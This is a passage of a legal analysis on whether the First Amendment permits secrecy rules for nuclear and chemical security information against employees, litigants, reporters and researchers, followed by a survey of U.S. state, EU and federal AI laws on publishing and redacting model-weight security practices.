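But Newman's reason for rejecting the government's comparisons would not help a nuclear plant's owner much. The owner has dealt with the NRC for years before any dispute about disclosure, unlike an internet company that receives an unexpected letter. I expect the owner would lose a challenge to a ban on revealing the guards' positions, probably even under strict scrutiny.

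### A guard who has left

A guard resigns and writes a memoir about her years at the plant. One chapter describes the night patrol route, and another describes colleagues who slept on duty and a supervisor who ignored her complaints.

She never worked for the government. *Snepp* depended on the special trust that the CIA placed in its officers, and on a law that told the agency's director to protect intelligence sources. A private security contractor is a different kind of employer, and any confidentiality agreement she signed with it is a private promise. But she passed an FBI check to see the protected material, and the U.S. Supreme Court suggested in another footnote that an employee's duties and access to secrets could create a relationship of trust without any written promise. She also learned the patrol route only because someone authorized to share it decided that she needed to know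 it, so the government's position is strong here.

The sleeping colleagues are different because she saw them herself, and although she was at work, she didn't learn about them from a protected document. The justices warned in *Butterworth* that Florida's ban could silence people who knew of official wrongdoing. If she adds that the NRC received her complaint and did nothing, she is criticizing the government, and Newman treated such criticism as a serious reason to scrutinize the FBI's gag.

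A court might avoid the constitutional question by reading the rule narrowly. The NRC's category of "other information" could cover a report of a sleeping guard if disclosure would significantly raise the chance of an attack. The statute on FBI letters allowed a gag to prevent danger to "any person", but Newman read it to cover only dangers connected with terrorism or spying investigations. A judge could likewise decide that a past lapse, described without giving the post or the hour, isn't SGI.

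The guard also lacks a safe option that Snepp had but ignored, which was to submit the manuscript for review before publishing. The SGI rules have no such procedure and don't require the NRC to sue if it objects. She can ask NRC staff for advice, but the agency told POGO in 2003 that it had no obligation to say which sentences in POGO's letter it objected to. If she guesses wrong, she faces a civil penalty, or prison if a jury finds that she acted willfully, whereas Snepp lost his royalties.

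### A challenger who saw the plan in a licensing case

An intervenor is someone who joins an NRC licensing case, often to oppose the license. The presiding officer can let her see the Safeguards Information (SGI) that her case requires, under a protective order. Her position is close to that of the newspapers in *Seattle Times*, which had also criticized the other side, promised to keep writing about it, and obtained the documents only through a legal process.

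She would almost certainly lose if she published what she read there. But the U.S. Supreme Court approved the order against the newspapers in *Seattle Times* partly because it applied to only one stage of a lawsuit and left them free to print the same facts if they got them from another source. The SGI rule still applies after the licensing case has closed, and it binds anyone who "acquires" protected details. Suppose a retired engineer independently tells the intervenor the same patrol times she saw in the file. A *Seattle Times* order would let her repeat what he said, but the SGI rule would not.

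Another difference is that a trial judge set the terms in Rhinehart's case, while in an NRC proceeding the presiding officer who sets them works for the agency whose decision the intervenor is challenging. A federal appeals court can still review the proceeding's outcome.

### What helps the SGI rule in court, and what hurts it

Congress wrote section 147 more carefully than the original gag on FBI letters. Section 147 requires that disclosure make theft or sabotage significantly more likely. On paper, that is at least as demanding as the standard Newman accepted, which required the government to have a good reason to believe that harm "may result". The statute also orders the NRC to use the minimum restrictions, and it covers a narrow subject. Without revealing details such as lock combinations, a company, a guard and an intervenor can all argue that the plant is badly defended, that the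 NRC is too lax or that ten responders aren't enough.

Those protections are weaker in practice than they appear. The NRC made its finding of harm once, for whole categories, and a company employee decides which documents belong in them. Newman would not accept a senior FBI official's general assurance about one letter, so a judge following him would want the government to explain why a particular patrol route still needs to be secret. That would be easy for a current route and harder for one that the plant abandoned in 1995.

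The lack of an end date is therefore a weakness. The Court in *Butterworth* objected to a ban that ran "into the indefinite future", and the FBI gag orders upheld in 2017 had scheduled reviews. In theory, SGI stays secret only as long as the danger lasts, but someone has to notice that the danger has passed. The rule might be easier to defend today if the NRC had kept the ten-year review from its 2006 draft.

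The hardest question is whether *Freedman* applies at all. The SGI rule looks like an ordinary law that punishes people after a disclosure. Nobody expects the government to sue before enforcing a law against revealing trade secrets, because the accused gets a trial. If a court sees the rule this way, the lack of automatic review does little to weaken it. The rule looks more like the FBI's gag when an official tells a particular person to stop, as the NRC told POGO. Newman's solution would suit that situation, since the NRC could ask a judge to confirm its order within a few weeks if the speaker objected. Such disputes seem to be rare, so this would add little work for the agency.

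The Ninth Circuit and the New York court might answer differently. The Ninth Circuit did not require the government to follow *Freedman* procedures for classified information that Twitter had only because of government demands. A nuclear company could distinguish that case because its plan isn't classified and it wrote the plan itself.

### The chemical program's open-ended category

The ban on revealing CVI has one advantage over the SGI rule. Whether it applied depended mostly on where the information came from, as with the order in *Seattle Times*, so the chlorine company could still talk about its own inventory sheet.

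Its ninth category covered other information that the Secretary of Homeland Security judged similar to the eight listed kinds. This category is harder to defend because it required no finding of harm. The 2006 law also did not require officials to keep restrictions to a minimum. A former employee could have objected that an official might add a topic after she had spoken about it. But because the information had to be similar to the listed kinds, a judge could have upheld the category by reading it to mean information about weaknesses that a terrorist could use. The penalties were also milder, with no prison term.

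These questions would matter again mainly if Congress revived the program with the same wording.

### Why the question is still open

No well-known court decision rules on whether the First Amendment lets the government enforce the SGI or CVI rule against a company, its staff or a party to a licensing case. The closest disputes ended without a ruling on that question. POGO threatened to sue over its Indian Point letter, then agreed to remove some passages. The Supreme Court decided Robert MacLean's case by interpreting the whistleblower statute. The neighbors of Diablo Canyon wanted to see the NRC's secret analysis, so the Ninth Circuit had no reason to decide whether they could repeat it.

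The people with the best information also have reasons not to test the rule. A licensee depends on the NRC for its business, an employee risks her job as well as a penalty, and an intervenor who broke a protective order would ruin her own case. Smith, the Florida reporter, took less risk by suing for a declaration before he published. A former guard could try the same before publishing her chapter on the sleeping colleagues, but she would have to persuade a judge that the threat of a penalty was real.

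## Can the government punish reporters, researchers and neighbors who reveal security information?

The SGI rule covers anyone who acquires protected details, including a reporter who receives a leaked physical security plan. The CVI rule also covered outsiders while it was in force. The government's best arguments against a company or a guard depend on some earlier dealing with the speaker, such as a license, an FBI check or a protective order. It has had no such dealing with a reporter who has no NRC license, no job at the plant and no part in a licensing case, so it must justify silencing her by the danger of what she would publish.

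### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing extracts from a classified government history of the Vietnam War, which a former Pentagon analyst had leaked. The government went to court to stop the *Times* and then the *Washington Post*. Later that month, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States*.

The Court's short unsigned opinion held that any prior restraint carries a heavy presumption against it, and that the government had not overcome the presumption. All nine justices also wrote separately. Justice Potter Stewart voted for the newspapers because he could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government lost even though the documents were classified and the source had broken the rules by leaking them. The NRC would have a weaker case,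 since SGI isn't classified.

But Justice Byron White, whose opinion Stewart joined, warned that the newspapers could still be prosecuted even though the government had failed to get an injunction. He wrote that he would have no difficulty upholding convictions on facts that would not justify stopping publication in advance. The government never charged the newspapers, so no court decided whether they could be convicted.

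### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later the government won an injunction. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 an editor sent it to the Department of Energy to have its technical accuracy checked. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data, the classified category for nuclear weapons design, and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

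Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, gave three reasons for treating the article differently from the Pentagon Papers. The Pentagon Papers described events three to 20 years old. The government had not convincingly explained how publishing them would harm national security, beyond causing some embarrassment. And Congress had passed a specific law against disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe that it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

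Morland argued that he had used only public sources. Judge Robert Warren accepted that some of the information was public, but found that no public source correctly described the type of design used in American weapons. He doubted that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He compared publishing it to publishing troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 a government could prevent.

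He based his opinion mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk". He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that error, while wrongly ruling against the government might lead to nuclear war. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Warren offered the two sides mediation, and when they didn't agree to it, he issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical passages. The magazine appealed. In September 1979, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) is a one-word entry, "Dismissed". The Progressive ran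 the article on the cover of its November issue, after the injunction had delayed it by six months.

Parker (2009) wrote in the First Amendment Encyclopedia that the opinion in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* still serves as precedent for later decisions on classified information. Judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. A single trial judge wrote it early in a case that no higher court reviewed, and he acknowledged that he knew of no earlier American injunction of the kind.

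Warren's ruling would also be hard to apply to a nuclear plant's security plan. He relied on the unique danger of thermonuclear weapons, and an attack on a reactor could be terrible but not on that scale. A leaked plan also loses some of its value once managers learn of the leak, because they can change the patrol times and locks within days, whereas nobody can change how a hydrogen bomb works. Still, the section of the Atomic Energy Act that authorized Warren's injunction also covers violations of the NRC's regulations, so the Attorney General could ask a court to stop a disclosure of SGI and would surely cite Warren's ruling.

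### Punishment after publication

The Supreme Court has also limited the government's power to punish people for publishing true information they obtained lawfully. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), state law made it a crime to reveal the confidential proceedings of a commission that investigated judges. The *Virginian-Pilot* accurately reported that the commission was investigating a judge, and a court fined the newspaper's owner $500. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. It noted that more than 40 states with similar commissions had managed without criminal penalties for outsiders, and that Virginia could protect much of the secrecy by controlling its own staff better.

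Virginia's legislature had in effect declared such disclosures dangerous, and the state's courts deferred to that judgment. The Supreme Court refused to, holding that judges must examine the danger for themselves when speech is at stake. That casts doubt on the NRC's single finding of harm for whole categories of SGI. After *Landmark*, an outsider could insist that the government prove that her particular disclosure was dangerous.

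*Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989) began when a sheriff's department mistakenly left a police report containing a rape victim's full name in its pressroom. A trainee reporter copied the name, and the newspaper printed it, contrary to its own policy. The victim sued under a Florida law against publishing such names, and a jury awarded her $100,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award 6–3. It held that when a newspaper lawfully obtains true information about a matter of public significance, the state may punish publication only to serve an interest of the highest order. The Court declined to say that a state could never punish such publication.

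In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), an unknown person had secretly recorded a phone call between two teachers' union officials in Pennsylvania, one of whom talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members. The head of a local taxpayers' group found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to a radio host, who played it on the air. Federal law forbade anyone to disclose a recording they had reason to know had been made illegally. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this law could not be applied to the broadcast, because a stranger's crime did not remove protection from speech about a matter of public concern.

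Two of the six justices in the majority, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, agreed only on narrow grounds. They stressed that the broadcasters had done nothing illegal themselves and that the speaker had threatened violence, which left him little claim to privacy. Without their votes the broadcasters would have lost, so the government could argue that *Bartnicki* doesn't protect publishing every leaked secret.

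### Documents that the Navy filed by mistake

Unlike these cases, a dispute over a submarine base in Washington state involved unclassified security details about a nuclear site. Trident submarines, which carry nuclear missiles, go to Naval Base Kitsap for maintenance. The Navy wanted to build a second wharf there for handling the missiles and published a study of the environmental effects, but blacked out three appendices in full.

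The Navy classed the appendices as Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. The test for that category, which closely resembles the one for SGI, is whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to do harm by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion, sabotage or illegal weapons production.

A peace group called Ground Zero sued to stop construction. One of its fellow plaintiffs was Glen Milner, who had won the Supreme Court case about explosives maps the year before. During the lawsuit the Navy revealed that the military's explosives safety board had not accepted the risks of the plan, because an accident with one missile might set off others. The Secretary of the Navy had accepted them instead, and the published study had not mentioned the board's objection.

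The Navy also filed documents on the court's public docket that it later said it should have withheld. At the Navy's request, the trial judge, Ronald Leighton, sealed them in November 2012 and ordered the plaintiffs not to distribute them further. Ground Zero had already sent some to journalists, and versions were available elsewhere.

Judge Marsha Berzon wrote for a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel in *Ground Zero Center v. U.S. Dep't of the Navy* (2017). The Navy compared the order to the one in *Seattle Times*, which had stopped newspapers from printing what they learned through pretrial discovery. Berzon rejected the comparison because discovery passes privately between opponents, while the Navy had placed these documents where anyone could read them. Ground Zero compared the order to the injunctions against the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. She rejected that comparison too,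 because a judge has some control over how the parties to a lawsuit use what they get from it.

She chose a standard between the two. A judge could keep restricting Ground Zero only after finding a compelling reason and explaining its factual basis "without relying on hypothesis or conjecture". The government had to show with specific facts that releasing a particular document would harm national security, even if the Navy could lawfully have withheld that document originally. She also read the order as allowing the plaintiffs to distribute any document they got from a source outside the lawsuit, even if Ground Zero had given it to that source before the order.

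The case went back to Leighton, and nothing happened for three years, until an internal audit showed that it was still open. The Navy then asked him to find the restrictions justified. Leighton (2020) refused in *Ground Zero Center for Non-Violent Action v. Department of the Navy*. The plaintiffs had shown that they got seven of the 11 documents from other sources. For the remaining four, the Navy's witnesses testified only that disclosure "could" cause harm. Leighton also counted the delay against the Navy, since eight years had passed since its mistake.

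An outsider accused of revealing SGI could cite this case because the two secrecy categories are very similar, and a label alone was not enough to justify silence. The panel compromised on a lower standard because Ground Zero was a party to the lawsuit, so someone who has never been in court with the government should get at least as much protection. The Navy's handling of the appendices also suggests how unreliable such labels can be. It released one of the three in full during the lawsuit, explaining that different reviewers had made different decisions.

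The case is a limited precedent. The Navy had published the documents itself, unlike a plant whose plan is stolen. The ruling also concerned a judge's order, not a fine or a prosecution under a regulation.

### The NRC and the Indian Point letter

The best-documented NRC action against an outsider is its 2003 threat to POGO, a watchdog group, over a letter about mock attacks at Indian Point. Brian (2004), in *Speech by POGO's Executive Director Danielle Brian*, told an NRC conference that the agency's General Counsel had threatened criminal prosecution.

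The NRC had spoken publicly about the same exercises first, when its chairman wrote to New York's members of Congress that the exercises showed a "strong defensive strategy and capability". POGO was answering him. An agency that praises a plant's defenses and then invokes secrecy against the reply controls what the public hears from both sides, whatever its motive.

The version that POGO published after negotiations is still very critical. It says that all three exercises took place between four and six in the afternoon, and that the mock attackers were guards from another plant who had no training as attackers and had to cross open fields in daylight. One exercise stopped when Coast Guard personnel, who had not been told about it, threatened to use live ammunition. If the NRC could accept the publication of these details, its first demand, that POGO withdraw the whole letter, was far broader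 than necessary. A court would probably have agreed, but POGO never had to file its lawsuit.

The threat matched the agency's public position that year. The NRC's *RIS 2003-08* (2003), a notice about protecting SGI, pointed out that the agency's penalties, then up to $120,000 per violation, also applied to people without licenses. The NRC's *All Licensees Authorized To Manufacture or Initially Transfer Items Containing Radioactive Material* (2004), an order dated November 25, 2003, addressed certain manufacturers and "All Other Persons Who Obtain Safeguards Information" described in the order. It took effect immediately, so it could bind people who didn't know about it.

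### A reporter with a leaked plan

Suppose a guard mails a reporter the plant's security plan, which requires 14 armed responders on every shift, along with payroll records showing that only nine have been working. The reporter did not ask for either.

*Bartnicki* is her best precedent. The guard may have broken the law, but she didn't help him, and the public has an obvious interest in knowing when a plant breaks its promises. The government would reply that she did break the law, because she was not authorized to have SGI. *Florida Star* left this question open. The Court noted that Florida had not made it illegal to receive the victim's name, and it did not decide whether a state could. But if the government could remove a reporter's protection simply by forbidding her to receive information, *Florida Star* would protect very little, so a court would probably be reluctant to accept the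 government's argument.

What she prints would matter more. An injunction against the whole story would almost certainly fail. A judge might stop her from printing patrol times or the locations of hidden alarms, but the government would have to explain why the plant couldn't change them. A penalty for reporting the shortage of guards would be hard to defend, since the company can hire more guards. If she printed a current patrol timetable that added nothing to her story, a penalty might stand, because preventing sabotage of a reactor is about as strong an interest as a government can claim.

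### A neighbor with a camera

A neighbor who photographs the plant's fence from a public road faces less risk of punishment. The SGI rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, doesn't cover drawings or alarm layouts of features that the public can easily see, and her photograph shows only such features.

She takes more risk if she sits on the road for a month and writes down when each patrol passes. Her log isn't a drawing or an alarm layout, so that exception doesn't help her. But the item on patrol schedules covers only the company's own orders and procedures, so the NRC would have to rely on the broader item for "other information" and show that the log met that item's test of harm.

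Even if the log met that test, she gathered the facts herself by watching from a place where she was allowed to be. In *Butterworth*, the Supreme Court protected a reporter's own knowledge from a secrecy rule even though he had testified before a grand jury. The government would also struggle to show that silencing her protects the plant, since an attacker could watch from the same road.

### A researcher with public records

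A researcher might study building permits, satellite images and old licensing documents, and conclude that attackers could disable a plant's cooling by destroying a pump house outside the fence. All her sources are public, but nobody has combined them before. The rule covers "engineering and safety analyses" that reveal site-specific details and meet the test of harm, and it has no exception for analyses based on public sources. Its drafters did consider that harmless facts could reveal a secret when combined, because the rule also requires holders who release an old document to make sure that no one could combine it with unprotected information to reveal SGI.

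The NRC (2008) left it to people who challenge licenses to decide whether their own analyses are Safeguards Information (SGI), and they risk the usual penalties if they get it wrong. Researchers who aren't part of a hearing have the same problem, and cautious ones might never publish.

*Progressive* is the government's best case here, because Morland said he had done much the same thing. Warren cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, to show that a skilled person can extract secrets from public material. By this reasoning, the harder the researcher's inference was to make, the more the government could restrict it. That has some logic, but it gives the least protection to the people most likely to find a weakness that the company and the NRC have missed.

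The rulings since 1979 favor her. She obtained everything lawfully, no one leaked anything, and under *Landmark* the government would have to prove that her article was dangerous. It would need stronger evidence than the testimony of the Navy's witnesses, who said only that harm could follow. A court that upheld a penalty would probably limit it to precise instructions for an attack, and she could leave those out.

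She could also take the problem to the NRC first. POGO tried this with a weakness involving fences and storm drains. By Brian's account, the agency did not investigate because the group hadn't named particular plants, and Brian suspected it would have investigated the group if she had named them. The agency's side isn't public, but a researcher who heard the story might well decide to say nothing.

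### A requester who is refused the plan

The fourth person asks the NRC for the plan under FOIA, and the agency refuses. Unlike the other three, she has no First Amendment claim.

In *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), a television station wanted to film inside a California county jail where a prisoner had killed himself. The sheriff refused, though he later began monthly public tours without cameras. The Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for the sheriff. Chief Justice Warren Burger, in an opinion that only two other justices joined, concluded that the Constitution gives the press and public no general right to government information. Justice Stewart cast the fourth vote, agreeing that the press has no greater right of access than the public. The Court unanimously confirmed the point in *McBurney v. Young* (2013), when it held that Virginia could limit its public records law to its own citizens because nobody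 has a constitutional right to all the information such laws provide.

The main exception is the courts, where the public has a limited constitutional right to attend proceedings and read filings. That right rarely helps anyone get a security plan, because the government can ask to file the plan under seal.

The requester can still sue under FOIA. The judge would ask whether the plan fits an exemption, which section 147 makes easy for the NRC to show. The agency doesn't have to prove a compelling interest or identify the harm this requester would do. The refusal doesn't restrict her speech. She can still publish it, accuse the plant of hiding something, or print the plan if she gets it another way, subject to the same rules the reporter faces.

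The Ground Zero case shows why this difference matters. The panel noted that the plaintiffs would "surely" have had no First Amendment right to distribute the documents if the Navy had filed them under seal. Because the Navy put them on the public docket instead, it needed a compelling reason to silence the people who read them, and it never gave one.

Refusing access isn't enough to prevent leaks, so a legislature that wants to prevent them also has to bind the company and its staff. That doesn't mean it has to threaten the reporter. In both *Landmark* and *Florida Star*, the Court expected the government to guard its secrets before punishing the people who learned them. Refusal also has a drawback. The Navy's secrecy kept the safety board's objection out of the public debate about the wharf until a lawsuit revealed it, and no one's right to speak could have revealed it sooner.

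## What do AI laws require companies to write about security, and what may they keep secret?

The public has no right to see a nuclear plant's security plan, but California requires large AI companies to describe on their websites how they protect their model weights. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's duties start in 2027 and 2028. All three states require publication and let companies black out sensitive parts. None forbids a company or its staff from revealing how it protects its models.

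### Which companies the state laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) contains the definitions that the other two states adopted. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) computing operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

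Only large developers have to write about security, but all frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model, tell the state about serious incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model could help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation in California, apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that misled the public would face no fine under the act.

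California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as "much narrower" and as relying on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

New York also softened its law, the RAISE Act. The governor signed the act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum for later violations fell from $30 million to $3 million.

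Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it (Zimmermann 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

### What the security section has to contain

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects. Most concern models' dangerous abilities, including how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does if so. For the seventh, the company must describe its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by outsiders or its own staff.

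SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection for the weights, describes no attacker that the company must be able to stop, and gives no agency the power to reject a framework. A nuclear plant, by contrast, has to show that it can defeat the design basis threat. An AI company might satisfy SB 53 by writing that it gives access to the weights only to staff who need them and logs every copy. It could probably leave out physical security, such as guards outside the storage room at night, because the requirement covers only cybersecurity.

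The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a little more than California's law, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject rather than how it "approaches" it. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that may consider requiring companies to publish more or to send it their frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's wording, and its framework requirement starts on January 1, 2028.

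A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, much as a nuclear licensee can be fined for leaving a guard post in its plan unstaffed. But the developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, whereas a nuclear licensee needs a license amendment before it weakens its plan. An AI company's lawyers therefore have good reason to promise little.

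### What a company may black out

The redaction clauses in the three acts are nearly identical. A developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

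The company applies this test itself, and no official has to check its redactions before publication. An attorney general who suspected a company of hiding an embarrassing weakness could sue it for failing to publish a compliant document, and the five-year rule preserves the evidence. But that suspicion would have to come from the redacted version alone. AI companies may also redact trade secrets, a ground the SGI rules lack, and this could cover a large part of their work.

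The clause allows secrecy but does not require it, so a company could publish every detail of its defenses. A former engineer could describe them at a conference without violating any of the three acts, though she might violate her confidentiality agreement or trade secret law.

The full framework normally stays with the company. That avoids most fights over public records, because a state can't release a document it doesn't have. It also avoids the problem CISA had in January 2024, when someone broke into a government system that held chemical companies' security files. But it also means no official routinely reads the full version.

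### What only officials see

Developers send two kinds of report to the state but not to the public. Large developers send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months. All frontier developers report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

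Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft, counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so most thefts are left out. If a spy copied a model and nobody was hurt, the company would probably not have to tell the state or the public. This gap is surprising because the laws require companies to describe how they prevent such thefts.

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use assessments from their public records laws. Within the government, California and Illinois let only officials with a "specific need to know" see the assessments. The nuclear and chemical rules use almost the same phrase, but these two AI laws apply it only to officials, and the company can publish its own assessment.

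Two of the exemptions appear to contain drafting errors. Illinois exempts employees' reports made under Section 30 of its act, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 is a general clause about other legal duties. New York exempts assessments submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. Judges would probably read both exemptions as the legislatures intended, though someone who wanted the records could argue for a literal reading.

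The public will get yearly reports with anonymized information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The laws cover so few companies that a report detailed enough to be useful may also reveal which company it is about.

### The auditors in Illinois

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor but may not tie the payment to the result.

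The auditor can see the unredacted framework and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The company may make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality. These controls resemble the handling rules for Safeguards Information (SGI), but the company imposes them and can relax them.

The audit report must assess the company's internal controls and describe any material departure from the act's requirements. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy, so the auditor normally knows more than the regulator. But the records exemption mentions unredacted reports "in the possession of" the two offices, which suggests the drafters expected them to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in an investigation.

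The audit also checks only whether the company has done what the act and its own framework require, so a company with a modest framework could pass every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reporting to verification. That is right, with the caveat that the company writes most of what the auditor verifies.

### Employees who report a danger

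California forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, or to use contracts to stop them from making such reports. These employees can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power over them or the problem. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to any employee who uses it.

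These rules cover only employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Others rely on California's general whistleblower law. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her without the report.

Illinois has similar protections without that rule on proof. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labor law. The California and Illinois sections don't protect someone who goes to a reporter, and neither does section 211, which protects nuclear workers. Unlike AI employees, nuclear workers also face a federal penalty if they disclose SGI.

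| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Description of weight security | How the company approaches it | "In detail" | How the company approaches it |
| Incident report due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

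### The European code sends more to the regulator

On security, the European Union's AI Act is closer to the nuclear rules than to the American disclosure laws, although Cooley groups parts of it with those laws. The Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect those models and the physical infrastructure they run on. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, belongs in this group. The three American acts instead require a company to describe its security and follow that description.

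Companies can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its chapter on safety and security requires a company to set a "security goal" naming the kinds of attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders and insiders. This resembles a design basis threat, except that the company writes it. Appendix 4 lists possible measures, such as background checks for people with access to model weights.

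A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to its framework and send it a report on each covered model. The company publishes summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and it can leave out details that would weaken its security. The AI Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential but, like the American acts, lets the company reveal its own arrangements.

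| | State AI laws | European code | Nuclear (SGI) and chemical (CVI) rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Publish, then redact | Send to the regulator, publish a summary if needed | Keep secret |
| Who has the full document | The company and, in Illinois, its auditor | The company and the AI Office | The company, the regulator and people with a need to know |
| Official approval | None | None required before use | Required |
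| May the company reveal its own details? | Yes | Yes | No |
| May an outsider publish a leaked copy? | The acts don't forbid it | The code doesn't forbid it | The rules forbid it |
| Status | In force or starting by 2028 | Voluntary | SGI in force; CVI lapsed in 2023 |

### What Washington has done so far

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2, 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The closest thing to a federal security duty is in military contracting. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 directed the Defense Department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, and to apply that framework to contractors. It doesn't affect developers that don't sell to the military.

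Such contracts could still reduce what companies publish. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and it lets companies redact information when needed to comply with federal law. If a Pentagon contract forbade a company to describe how it stores a model, SB 53 probably would not require the company to publish that description.

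The AI provisions that lawmakers were pressing in November 2026 to add to the 2027 defense bill would tighten controls on sales of advanced chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They would restrict who may buy or rent hardware, but wouldn't require anyone to write a plan for guarding model weights.

The main bill on AI developers is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as a cosponsor. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The duties described in that article would make companies disclose more, and none would require them to keep information secret.

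As introduced, the bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. That would have threatened much of what California, New York and Illinois had just enacted. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a rewritten version that would let stricter state laws stand. She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on. Democrats will control both chambers in January, so the stricter version has better prospects than it would have had this year, but President Trump would still have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

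The voluntary White House accord is no substitute for a law. The heads of Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Nvidia signed it with Trump on September 29. It calls for internal teams to monitor what the companies' models can do, outside auditors, and a board committee to oversee the reports, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. The article mentions no duty to publish anything and no penalty, so a company that ignored the accord would risk only its reputation.

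### Attempts to cancel the state laws

Without waiting for Congress, the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, told the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money for states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous.

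In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement in which it argued that a law like Colorado's AI Act is invalid where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law. The commission's argument looks weakest against the three frontier laws, because no general federal scheme governs the security of model weights.

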